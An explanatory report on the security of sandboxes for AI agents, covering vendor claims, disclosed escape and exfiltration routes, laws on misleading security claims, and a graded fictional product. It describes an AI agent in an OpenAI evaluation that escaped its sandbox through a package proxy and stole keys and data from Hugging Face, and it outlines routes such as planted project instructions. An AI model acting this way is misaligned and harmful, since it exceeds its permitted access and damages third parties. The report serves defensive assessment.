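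The damage depended on what the code could read. AgentCore gives the code credentials for a set of cloud permissions chosen by the customer, and the default set in AWS's starter kit covered every stored file and secret in the customer's account. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the same weakness to AWS in November 2025. It argues that customers trust Sandbox mode to keep data in, so they often give code there broad permissions that they would never give to code with open internet access.

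AWS changed both the product and its description, but not in a straight line:

| Date | AWS's action |
|---|---|
| 4 September 2025 | Reproduces BeyondTrust's first report |
| 1 November 2025 | Installs a fix, which it has withdrawn by 17 November |
| 23 December 2025 | Tells BeyondTrust that it will change the documentation instead of the service |
| 30 December 2025 | Rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 and awards the researcher a $100 gift card |
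| 15 April 2026 | Blocks this route, a month after BeyondTrust's public report |

According to the revised documentation quoted by Unit 42, the code could use Amazon's S3 storage service and perform name lookups. By May 2026, AWS's *Resource management* page described "limited external network access to AWS services" and mentioned only S3. The new wording fits the repaired service much better than the original wording did.

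Looking up a single unrelated public name while watching the test domain's records would have exposed the flaw before release. AWS's documents had explained from the beginning how code in Sandbox mode could use S3, which is hard to reconcile with "no external access". Unit 42 reasoned that if the code could reach a storage service, it probably needed some way to look up the service's address.

Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirms that AWS closed the lookup route, but shows that code can still send data to other organisations' S3 storage, including an attacker's. Sonrai does not call this a vulnerability, because S3 access is a documented feature. AWS can't know which storage each customer needs, and a new restriction could break existing uses. Customers who need tighter control can use another network mode that lets them choose which storage the code can reach.

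In October 2026, the security company AIR reported a different kind of leak in Vercel Sandbox. Customers can restrict a sandbox to a list of approved internet destinations using a firewall, which Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* page calls "a critical tool to prevent data exfiltration". Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that AIR found an agent could make an approved server contact an unapproved one and pass data to it. The sandbox itself never connected to the attacker's server, so all the traffic through its firewall was permitted.

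AIR co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had asked for time because it was not yet clear how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately comment to Smalley. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness, but could not rule it out.

An operator who tested only forbidden destinations would have seen every attempt fail and concluded that the firewall worked. A better test would also have examined what approved servers do with the data they receive, and watched for traffic from them to an outside test machine. Such a test can't be complete, because an operator may not control the approved servers or know all their features. Union.ai was right to warn its customers about lists of approved servers.

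### Incidents in model evaluations

Laboratories also use sandboxes when they test AI for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, an agent in an OpenAI evaluation left its sandbox and broke into the internal production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. GitLab (2026) reports that the agent took datasets, cloud keys and details of computing clusters.

The sandbox's approved network destinations included a package proxy, a server that fetches software for the machines behind it. The agent reached the internet through the proxy. According to a forensic reconstruction by Hugging Face, cited in Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model combined eight or nine previously unknown flaws in the proxy's software.

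Press reports use "escaped its sandbox" for three situations that require different evidence. In the first, somebody leaves a network connection open by mistake and the agent uses it. In the second, the network rules work as written, but the agent attacks a service they permit, as happened at OpenAI. In the third, the agent defeats the container or virtual machine around it. The OpenAI agent did not need to do this because the network already connected it to the proxy.

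Connection tests can reveal an open network, but here they would have shown OpenAI's rules working as intended. Checking the proxy for known flaws would have missed the ones the models used, because nobody had reported them. OpenAI could have learned more from an attack test that started inside the sandbox and targeted the proxy. It could also have asked what an attacker would be able to reach after taking over the proxy. If the proxy had been able to contact only the few outside servers that supply packages, controlling it would have been much less useful. GitLab points out that many software build systems and hosted sandboxes have the same arrangement as OpenAI's.

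Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that an outside company, Irregular, hosted the test environments that all three laboratories used. This does not establish that the laboratories shared a weakness. It also does not show whether Anthropic's and Meta's agents used a connection left open by mistake, attacked a permitted service or broke through an isolation layer, so neither incident counts towards the 13.

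### The failure of isolation itself

The only failure that broke isolation was found through Vercel's bug bounty. Vercel promises that the microVM separates each customer's code from the host and from other customers, even if the code has full control of the microVM's kernel. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found a flaw that let code with that control read the host's memory.

The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) places the flaw in the part of the host's Linux kernel that handles network traffic. The researcher, Yibelo, used it to read host memory on Vercel's live service, about 32 bytes at a time. He crashed and took control of a host only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. The article corrects Antipov's early report, which called this a KVM flaw and said he had used it to escape from Vercel's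 sandbox to the host.

Even the part demonstrated on the live service was serious, because a host's memory may contain data from several customers. Vercel says no participant in the challenge demonstrated access to customers' files or secrets. The crash would have stopped every sandbox on the host. Linux's developers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and merged a fix, which its author describes as "a defence in depth measure" and not a complete solution.

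Auditing the host's network code, or fuzzing it with the kinds of traffic a hostile microVM can send, would have been most likely to help find this flaw. A configuration audit or a list of missing patches would not have exposed it. pwn.ai found no mistake in Vercel's settings and considered the sandbox better hardened than is usual in the industry. Yibelo's team used GPT-5.6 Sol for the research, with people directing the work and checking the results.

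The flaw also shows that the hypothetical vendor's assurance case for its Firecracker product should have listed the host's network code as a route to the host's files.

### Counting the cases

| Where the protection failed | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation between sandbox and host | Vercel's host kernel | 1 |
| Trusted programs and add-ons | Three Cursor findings, Antigravity's tasks, Docker Desktop and Docker's agent kits | 6 |
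| Sandbox rules and shared files | Antigravity's denylist, Codex's approved commands and Cowork's shared file system | 3 |
| Network rules and permitted services | AgentCore, Vercel's firewall and OpenAI's package proxy | 3 |

Some of these choices are debatable. Cowork could go in the first row because the attack needed a kernel flaw, although that kernel was inside the virtual machine. Moving it would make two isolation failures out of 13. Seven of the 13 findings are Pillar's, and counting its series as a single case would leave one isolation failure out of seven. The Docker Desktop finding affects three products but counts once.

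None of the 13 cases was an engine failure, if "engine" means only the isolation software. Three involved AgentCore or Vercel Sandbox, which both use Firecracker, but Firecracker's own code caused none of the three. An engine's excellent record is therefore poor evidence of how a product handles name lookups, approved servers or the host's kernel.

### Why the count is not a failure rate

Engines may cause more than one in 13 sandbox failures, because the count leaves out flaws reported against an engine rather than a product. In the two years to May 2026, runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor had seven escape-class CVEs between them. Any of these could have affected products without producing a separate public case.

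Researchers also choose which weaknesses to look for. Pillar sells software that monitors what happens when a trusted program acts on an agent's files, and its summary of the seven findings promotes that software, so it has a reason to study and publicise such weaknesses. The findings are still credible, since Cursor fixed four of them and OpenAI paid for two, but they provide little evidence of how common other weaknesses are.

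A readable settings file or an open lookup service is often easier to find than a new kernel flaw. Rewards for reporting flaws also vary widely. BeyondTrust's researcher received a $100 gift card, while Vercel offered up to $50,000 for a single report.

Vercel's challenge paid only for live demonstrations, so researchers who spotted a likely flaw in the code but could not exploit it had little reason to report it. Vercel also excluded escapes from the container to the microVM's own kernel, because it does not treat the container as a security boundary. That is reasonable, but it means the results can't show how often such escapes are possible.

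Reported laboratory incidents are also biased towards those that somebody notices. OpenAI's agent damaged another company, which then investigated. An agent that used an open connection and harmed nobody might never become public. Researchers also rarely list the products they attacked without success, so nobody can calculate what proportion of sandboxes failed.

### Disputes over scope

Several vendors replied that a finding was outside their threat model or depended on a user's choice. Such replies can be fair, because a vendor can't reasonably be held responsible for settings it doesn't control. gVisor's policy on deliberately shared folders is an example.

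A finding is best judged against what the vendor had told users at the time, and by that test AWS's argument is weak. AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that name lookups were on to support S3, but it had told customers that Sandbox mode had no external access. It had also rated the flaw 7.5 and briefly installed a fix, so it evidently saw a security problem. Its argument became stronger once it corrected the documentation, but the correction could not help customers who had already assigned broad permissions and did not read the page again.

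The Docker Desktop finding is harder to judge because three vendors received nearly the same report and reached different conclusions. Cursor accepted it as a high-severity flaw. OpenAI agreed that Codex's behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to issue a CVE. The company said Codex blocks connections to local services such as Docker unless the user's settings explicitly allow them.

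OpenAI has a good reason to rate a non-default weakness lower, but Lisichkin reports that turning on Codex's general network access was enough to make the attack work. A user who did this would expect the agent to download packages, but might not expect it to gain write access to the whole home folder. If Codex now requires a separate permission for Docker, as OpenAI's description of its "current" model suggests, OpenAI's argument holds for the current version but leaves open what users of the tested version had agreed to. Repeating the test on both versions with only general network access turned on could resolve this.

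Google's Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already covered the risk. A clear warning can make a finding a known limitation instead of a broken promise if users see it when they turn on the relevant feature, but it does not reduce the harm. A customer comparing Gemini CLI with Cursor needs to know that Cursor closed this route, while Gemini CLI's developers chose to document it.

Google accepted that both Antigravity reports described valid vulnerabilities but considered them difficult to exploit. For one of them, it said an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a project containing planted instructions. That is little reassurance for a coding agent, because developers routinely open projects that other people wrote. It is even less for a feature named "Secure Mode", which will appeal most to users who worry about such projects.

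Vercel can less easily make this kind of argument, because its bounty rules treated sending data past the firewall as a break in the sandbox, even if the microVM remained intact. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* has a section headed "A network bypass can be a sandbox escape". By that standard, AIR's finding is a failure of the product, and Vercel's customers can reasonably expect a fix or a change to the firewall's description.

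A product's behaviour can also make it unsuitable for some customers even when it doesn't break the vendor's promises. AgentCore's documentation now discloses S3 access, so the route Sonrai described doesn't break a promise. But a hospital can't rely on Sandbox mode if the code analysing its patient records must have no way to send them elsewhere.

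## What vendors say in public and how to judge it

Customers usually read a vendor's promises on its security page, which can change at any time. In September 2026, E2B said customers could not yet run its sandboxes in their own Microsoft Azure accounts. By mid-October, it listed Azure as an option. Anyone who depends on a statement should keep a dated copy, since the vendor may have reworded it by the time something goes wrong.

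### Eight offerings compared

The two tables below cover seven commercial products and the local sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most entries come from the vendors' own documentation, including Modal's security page, Daytona's *Isolation*, Vercel's *Understanding Sandboxes* and Cloudflare's *Sandbox security*. The description of Claude Code's engine comes from Cohen and Fogel's comparison of 14 sandboxes, *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (2026).

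"Not found" means a search of the vendor's security pages didn't find the item. The vendor may publish it elsewhere or keep it private.

| Product and date | Engine | Engine version | Threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, October 2026 | Firecracker | Not found for the hosted service | Not found |
| Modal, November 2026 | gVisor or microVMs | Not found | Not found |
| Daytona, May to December 2026 | Containers with Sysbox, or virtual machines | Not found | In a public white paper |
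| Vercel, August 2026 | Firecracker | Not found | Hostile code that controls the microVM's kernel |
| Cloudflare, November 2026 | Not found | Not found | Code that uses everything within its reach |
| AWS AgentCore, undated | MicroVMs; engine's name not found | Not found | Not found |
| Docker Sandboxes, undated | Docker's own virtual machine monitor | Not found | A list of what crosses the microVM boundary |
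| Claude Code, February 2026 | Seatbelt on Macs, Bubblewrap on Linux | Not found | Not found |

| Product and date | Hardening guide | Patch policy | Outside test report | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, October 2026 | Not found | Not found | Under a confidentiality agreement | Not found |
| Modal, November 2026 | Brief advice | Critical flaws in 24 hours, high in a week | Testers mentioned; report not found | Private, by invitation |
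| Daytona, May to December 2026 | Network settings | Critical flaws in 24 hours, high in 7 days | Summary on request | $100 to $1,000 |
| Vercel, August 2026 | Network settings | Not found | Not found | Public, for two weeks; up to $50,000 a report |
| Cloudflare, November 2026 | Yes | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| AWS AgentCore, undated | Yes, for its Runtime service | Not found | Auditors mentioned; sandbox report not found | Not found |
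| Docker Sandboxes, undated | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Claude Code, undated | Yes | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The most consistent gap is the engine's version, which customers need when they check whether a newly announced flaw affects them.

Modal and Daytona publish almost identical patch deadlines, but how strict a deadline is depends on when it starts counting. Modal counts from the day a fix becomes available and sets the severity partly by its own assessment of how the flaw affects Modal. gVisor's developers have often released a fix months before announcing the flaw. During those months Modal may have no severity rating to apply, so the deadline gives customers little assurance unless Modal also installs ordinary gVisor releases promptly.

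Two vendors have taken opposite positions on publishing code. In *Built in the open*, E2B invites customers to "Audit the code, not a whitepaper". Daytona (2026) closed its production code on 11 June, arguing that AI can now search a public codebase for flaws faster than any human team. In October it published an 18-page white paper, which anyone can download, on its isolation, threat model and other security practices. The white paper is a reasonable substitute for customers who would never have read the code. But Andronchik and Lokhmakov found Daytona's privileged containers by reading the code, and outsiders can no longer check that way whether the current product still uses them. E2B's customers can audit its code, but they can't confirm that the hosted service runs the same code.

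### Treating an engine as proof

E2B writes that hypervisor isolation "is what makes it safe to run untrusted or AI-generated code". In its comparison with ordinary containers, Vercel writes that the "microVM boundary prevents escapes". Both companies do use microVMs, but whether their claims hold also depends on the host's kernel, the settings and the updates. Vercel last updated its page on 25 August 2026, during the bounty programme through which a researcher showed that code in a microVM could read its host's memory.

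E2B also says that a kernel exploit in the sandbox "still needs a Firecracker escape to reach the host". This is a better claim because it describes an obstacle instead of promising safety, but it is still slightly too strong. The flaw found through Vercel's programme was in the host's network code, so an attacker could use it without breaking Firecracker itself.

NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* makes a stronger claim for OpenShell, the company's sandbox for agents. NVIDIA claims that container escapes cannot bypass OpenShell's system-call filter or Landlock, the Linux feature it uses to restrict access to files. Both can still restrict a process that has broken out of its container's view of the host. But the host's kernel enforces them, so an attacker who takes over that kernel can switch them off. "Kernel-level isolation"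 may also lead a customer to expect a separate kernel for each sandbox, which these mechanisms don't provide.

A related mistake is to credit a product with its engine's properties. Modal's *How to Run Untrusted Code Safely in Production with AI Sandboxes* correctly explains that gVisor never passes a program's system calls straight to the host. It then credits gVisor with "blocking the kernel-level exploits that standard containers leave exposed". gVisor blocks many of these exploits, but its developers acknowledge that its main component still makes some system calls to the host. The argument also doesn't cover Modal's other kind of sandbox, which runs in a virtual machine.

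Customers may assume that one product's test results apply to another, even when the vendor doesn't suggest it. Docker points out that its agent sandboxes use a custom virtual machine monitor, so readers should not expect the same start-up time and memory use as Firecracker. Firecracker's security record doesn't apply either, because the code is different.

### Certificates and tests with missing details

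HIPAA, the main American law on the privacy of health records, requires technical safeguards. E2B lists its own, including a separate microVM for each sandbox, and says they are "independently tested under SOC 2 Type II". SOC 2 doesn't require an auditor to try to break out of a sandbox, though a reader could easily take E2B's wording to mean that one did. An auditor may have confirmed that E2B starts a microVM for each sandbox, if E2B included that in its list of controls.

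Modal advertises "SOC 2 Type II certification with no deviations found". That is a good result, but SOC 2 isn't a certification, and the advertisement doesn't give the period the audit covered. Modal (2025) announced its first completed Type II audit in January 2025, so a customer reading the advertisement in late 2026 needs to ask which report it refers to. AWS makes an even broader claim for AgentCore, that outside auditors "regularly test and verify the effectiveness of our security" as part of its compliance programmes. That doesn't tell a customer whether any auditor examined AgentCore's isolation.

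Modal also says it hires outside firms for penetration tests, but gives no scope, date or result. Daytona says an outside firm tests its product at least once a year and that the tests cover sandbox isolation. A customer would still need to know the firm's name, how many days it spent testing and which flaws remain unfixed.

Modal says it runs test programs that continuously check whether applications and networks remain isolated from each other. These could be more useful than an annual test because they could catch a setting that breaks during an update. If Modal published what the programs attempt and how often the checks have failed, customers could use the results as evidence.

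Vercel reports that its chief technology officer recently had an AI model without safeguards try to escape Vercel Sandbox. The model failed, but it mapped the microVM's kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas and wrote a fuzzer, which suggests a serious attempt. Vercel doesn't name the model or give its budget or the number of attempts, so nobody can repeat the test or compare it with another.

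### A perfect score on the vendor's own test

VectorCertain announced in a press release, *An AI Escaped Its Sandbox, Emailed a Researcher* (2026), that its SecureAgent software had stopped all 831 attempted sandbox escapes in a test. Claude wrote all 1,000 test scenarios. The other 169 were legitimate actions, and SecureAgent wrongly blocked six of them.

VectorCertain writes that it "has independently validated" SecureAgent, but it credits the results to "VectorCertain Internal". It also cites a method from MITRE, a non-profit that evaluates security products. VectorCertain ran that evaluation itself, so citing the method does not show that MITRE assessed SecureAgent.

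VectorCertain also understates its false-positive rate. It reports 0.60%, which is six false positives divided by all 1,000 scenarios. Only the 169 legitimate actions could produce a false positive, so the rate is 3.6%. For every 1,000 legitimate actions a customer's agents perform, that means about 36 false positives instead of six.

SecureAgent examines each action before it runs and decides whether to allow it. In the test, it recognised all 831 escape attempts, which Claude had written. By the 3/n rule, this puts its miss rate below about 0.4% for similar attempts. The result does not show how well any sandbox would resist an attempt that SecureAgent failed to recognise.

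### "Isolation" with a way out

AWS promised "complete isolation with no external access" in AgentCore's Sandbox mode while code there could still look up public domain names. According to AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, an optional rule in AWS's tool for checking customers' settings requires a private network and marks both Sandbox and Public modes as non-compliant. Customers who had turned on that rule would have had a clearer warning than the name "Sandbox" provides.

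The private option has had a similar problem. In May 2026, AWS described it as a way to reach a company's own systems "while maintaining network isolation from the public internet". A month earlier, haitmg.pl's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* had reported tests in which name lookups still got out unless the customer added a separate DNS firewall. Customers who switched to the private option to avoid the leak in Sandbox mode could therefore have had the same leak again.

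Daytona states that its sandboxes "are isolated by default", but this is true only of isolation from other sandboxes. On the higher account tiers, code can contact the whole internet by default, and on the lower tiers it can still reach package registries and some other services. Daytona discloses this in a table on the same page, so a careful reader won't be misled.

Even that narrower claim has been too strong. In a version of its security exhibit from late May 2026, Daytona said its design ensured that one customer's environment "cannot interact with another's". Daytona already had reason to doubt this because of the Copy Fail kernel flaw four weeks earlier. According to its *Trust Center*, the flaw created a "theoretical path" for one sandbox to corrupt file content visible to others on the same host. Daytona says it fixed all its infrastructure within 12 hours and has no evidence of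 an attack. It could have accurately reassured customers by writing, "We design sandboxes so that customers cannot interact, and we fixed the one known exception on 30 April."

### More candid statements

A company's marketing and documentation can differ widely, as Cloudflare's do. In September 2026, Cloudflare promised customers on its product page, *Sandboxes*, that they could run untrusted code "with zero risk to your infrastructure". In its November documentation, Cloudflare explains how a test program downloaded by a coding agent could read an access token from the project's settings and send it to any server the sandbox can contact. Cloudflare warns that "Every opening is also a way out" and turns off internet access for containers by default.

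The same documentation advises customers to give each user a separate sandbox and to show any web page from a sandbox on a separate domain. A page shown on the customer's main site could use a visitor's login there. This advice contradicts the promise of zero risk and is much more useful.

Cloudflare's advice on secrets has also changed. In a preview version of its documentation from August 2026, Cloudflare told developers to "Use environment variables for secrets". By November, it was warning that all code in a sandbox can read environment variables, and it recommended adding credentials to requests only after the requests leave the sandbox. Developers who followed the earlier advice should check their old code.

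Daytona was unusually frank about a flaw it fixed on 9 April 2026, which had let anyone with command-line access to a sandbox read certain login keys from its memory. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but added that an attack would look like normal traffic in its records, "so we can't prove a clean negative". It told affected customers that they had to replace their keys.

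Smolagents, Hugging Face's open-source library for building agents, runs an agent's Python code by default in a restricted interpreter on the user's computer. Hugging Face similarly warns in its documentation that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure, and recommends a container or a remote sandbox for stronger isolation. A developer can act on this warning before anyone has found a specific flaw.

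Vendors can also be candid about products they build on. Dreadnode, a security company, runs its customers' agents in E2B's microVMs. Its *Sandbox isolation and network access* warns that "compute isolation does not imply network isolation", because most Dreadnode sandboxes can contact public services.

Docker lists several deliberate connections between an agent's microVM and the developer's computer. The agent can usually change the project's files, and it can ask the computer to sign things with the developer's login keys, though it can't copy the keys. Unless the developer opts out, supported agents also share a folder of "skills", reusable instructions that persist between sandboxes. A hostile agent might be able to leave instructions there for a later one. Docker doesn't mention that danger in its list, but it does name the folder, so customers can ask about it.

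### How buyers check claims

Large customers often begin with a questionnaire. Daytona offers a completed CAIQ Lite, a standard set of questions about cloud security, and E2B supplies a completed questionnaire by email. Questionnaires put vendors' answers in writing and make them easy to compare. But the answers are self-reported, and a general question such as "Do you separate customers' data?" is likely to get a "yes" from almost every vendor.

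Blaxel, another sandbox vendor, suggests better questions in its checklist, *Sandbox provider security assessment*. It advises buyers to ask for a recent penetration test of the sandbox itself and a list of the flaws that have affected the isolation layer. Blaxel then claims that an exploit in one of its own sandboxes "cannot reach the host system or other tenants", and buyers should ask it for the same evidence.

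Cohen and Fogel recommend asking whose data an attacker could reach if isolation failed, whether customers can influence which folders their sandboxes share, and how the vendor detects escape attempts. They also argue that a microVM holding cloud credentials "isn't meaningfully more secure than a container with the same credentials". They are right about the credentials, which hostile code could steal from either, but the microVM still protects the host better.

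Customers usually request certificates, audit reports and penetration test reports next. If the vendor shares a report only under a confidentiality agreement, customers can't discuss it with each other or ask outside experts about a doubtful finding unless the agreement allows it. A summary can also leave out the scope, so customers may not learn that nobody tested the sandbox.

In a trial, customers can check network rules and file access, but they can't safely attack a shared host, and some vendors, such as E2B, forbid it without written consent. Modal invites researchers into its private bounty programme and has them work from specially named accounts, which presumably helps its staff tell research from a real attack. A trial account's network rules may differ from those of the account a customer later buys. At Daytona, for example, moving from tier 2 to tier 3 opens the internet by default.

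Buyers look less closely at what the contract promises them if isolation fails. Daytona's security exhibit caps its liability for a security incident and excludes indirect losses. E2B can provide a certificate of liability insurance. Insurance is worth having, but it doesn't indicate how likely an escape is, and a customer whose secrets leak may lose far more than a year's fees. The same contract could require the vendor to report engine updates and allow an agreed attack test.

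### What the law adds

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers about security. Under its long-standing policy, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If the company says that tests prove the claim, it must have those tests. A vendor that advertised an "independently tested" sandbox when only its website had been tested would be taking a legal risk, even if nobody had escaped the sandbox.

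In January 2025, the FTC accused the web-hosting company GoDaddy of misleading customers about its security. The final order, issued in May 2025, bars GoDaddy from misrepresenting its security and requires regular outside assessments. The case followed several breaches. This is typical because regulators rarely have the time or access to test a claim beforehand. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, but state laws or their contracts may allow them to sue.

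Vendors that sell to the federal government also risk legal action if they misrepresent their products' security. In July 2025, Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold government agencies systems with security weaknesses while misrepresenting their security. The Justice Department alleged that the claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred. Illumina did not admit liability.

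The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force in December 2024 and takes effect in stages, imposes duties on companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must provide more details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. A weakness that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has exploited, such as the one AIR reported in Vercel's firewall, would not trigger this duty.

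The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess risks, fix flaws without delay and normally provide security updates for at least five years. They must also tell users what the product is for, what security it provides, which foreseeable uses could create serious risks and when support ends. These disclosures would fill some of the gaps in the two tables, but vendors still wouldn't have to publish attack tests. Hypervisors and container runtimes are listed as important products, which generally need an outside assessment unless they are open source and their technical documentation is public.

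The Act covers software that customers install and the remote services that software needs to work. A sandbox sold only as a cloud service will often fall outside the Act and come under the EU's separate cybersecurity rules for cloud providers. Two products with the same engine may therefore be subject to different legal requirements, depending on how customers receive them.

### Grading an invented product

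Suppose a company is considering Pinfold, a fictional cloud sandbox, in December 2026. The vendor makes six statements on its website and supplies evidence on request. The company also tries the product.

| Pinfold's statement | Evidence | Grade | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every session gets its own Firecracker microVM." | In October, an outside assessor checked 300 randomly chosen hosts, and all passed. | Supported | Checks since October |
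| "Escape-proof isolation, trusted by Amazon" | Firecracker's design documents | Unsupported | An attack test on Pinfold's own hosts |
| "Independently penetration-tested" | A summary of a five-day test of the website in March | Partly supported | A test that starts inside a microVM |
| "Offline mode cuts off the network." | In the trial, all outside connections failed, but a server that supplies packages still answered. | Partly supported | A test of what that server will forward |
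| "Critical fixes within 24 hours" | Records show that the last three took two, three and nine days to reach every host. | Unsupported | Records of fixes that met the deadline |
| "SOC 2-certified isolation" | A Type II report on staff access and code changes from January to June | Unsupported | Any audit or test of isolation |

The record of fixes is worse for Pinfold than a missing document would be, because it contradicts the statement. The vendor deserves some credit for handing it over. It could replace all six statements with accurate ones today:

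| Subject | Claim that fits the evidence |
|---|---|
| MicroVMs | In October 2026, an outside assessor checked 300 randomly chosen hosts. All ran each session in its own Firecracker microVM. |
| Escapes | Pinfold uses Firecracker, which Amazon also uses to separate customers. Nobody has tested whether code can escape from Pinfold's hosts. |
| Penetration test | In March 2026, outside testers spent five days on our website. They did not test the sandboxes. |
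| Offline mode | Code in Offline mode can contact our package server. In a customer's trial, its attempts to reach other addresses failed. |
| Fixes | Our last three critical fixes reached every host within nine days. |
| SOC 2 | An auditor tested our controls on staff access and code changes from January to June 2026. The audit did not cover isolation. |

Whether the company should buy Pinfold depends on what it wants to run. Suppose five analysts will use an agent to draw charts from public statistics. Their sandboxes hold no passwords, and an analyst checks each chart before anyone uses it. If another Pinfold customer broke out of their own sandbox and into these, they could read public figures or spoil a chart. The company can reasonably accept Pinfold as it is, despite the three unsupported statements, because it doesn't need any of them to be true.

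The decision would change if the analysts uploaded payroll records. Hostile code might then be able to send the records out through the package server, and an attacker in a neighbouring sandbox would have data worth stealing. The company should at least wait for tests of the package server and of the isolation between customers.

Now suppose the company wants to build a public service on Pinfold that lets anyone sign up, run code and store private projects. Some customers will be hostile, and they can open as many accounts as they can pay for. The inspection of 300 hosts can't rule out that about 1% lack the promised set-up, which now matters because an attacker could land on one. After each public announcement of a critical flaw, attackers could have up to nine days to use it. The statement about escapes is now the most important of the six, and it has no support. Under Singh and colleagues'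 proposed rule, the strong evidence about microVMs can't compensate for this, so the company should not launch the service on Pinfold yet.

To change that verdict, Pinfold would need to let skilled testers start with full control of a microVM and try to reach both the host and another customer's marked data. It would also have to install fixes faster, show how it protects against side channels and test the package server. Meanwhile, the company could ask Pinfold to give each of its customers a separate physical host, so that an attacker who escaped would find no other customer's sandbox there. The company would still need to know what the attacker could reach from that host over Pinfold's internal network.
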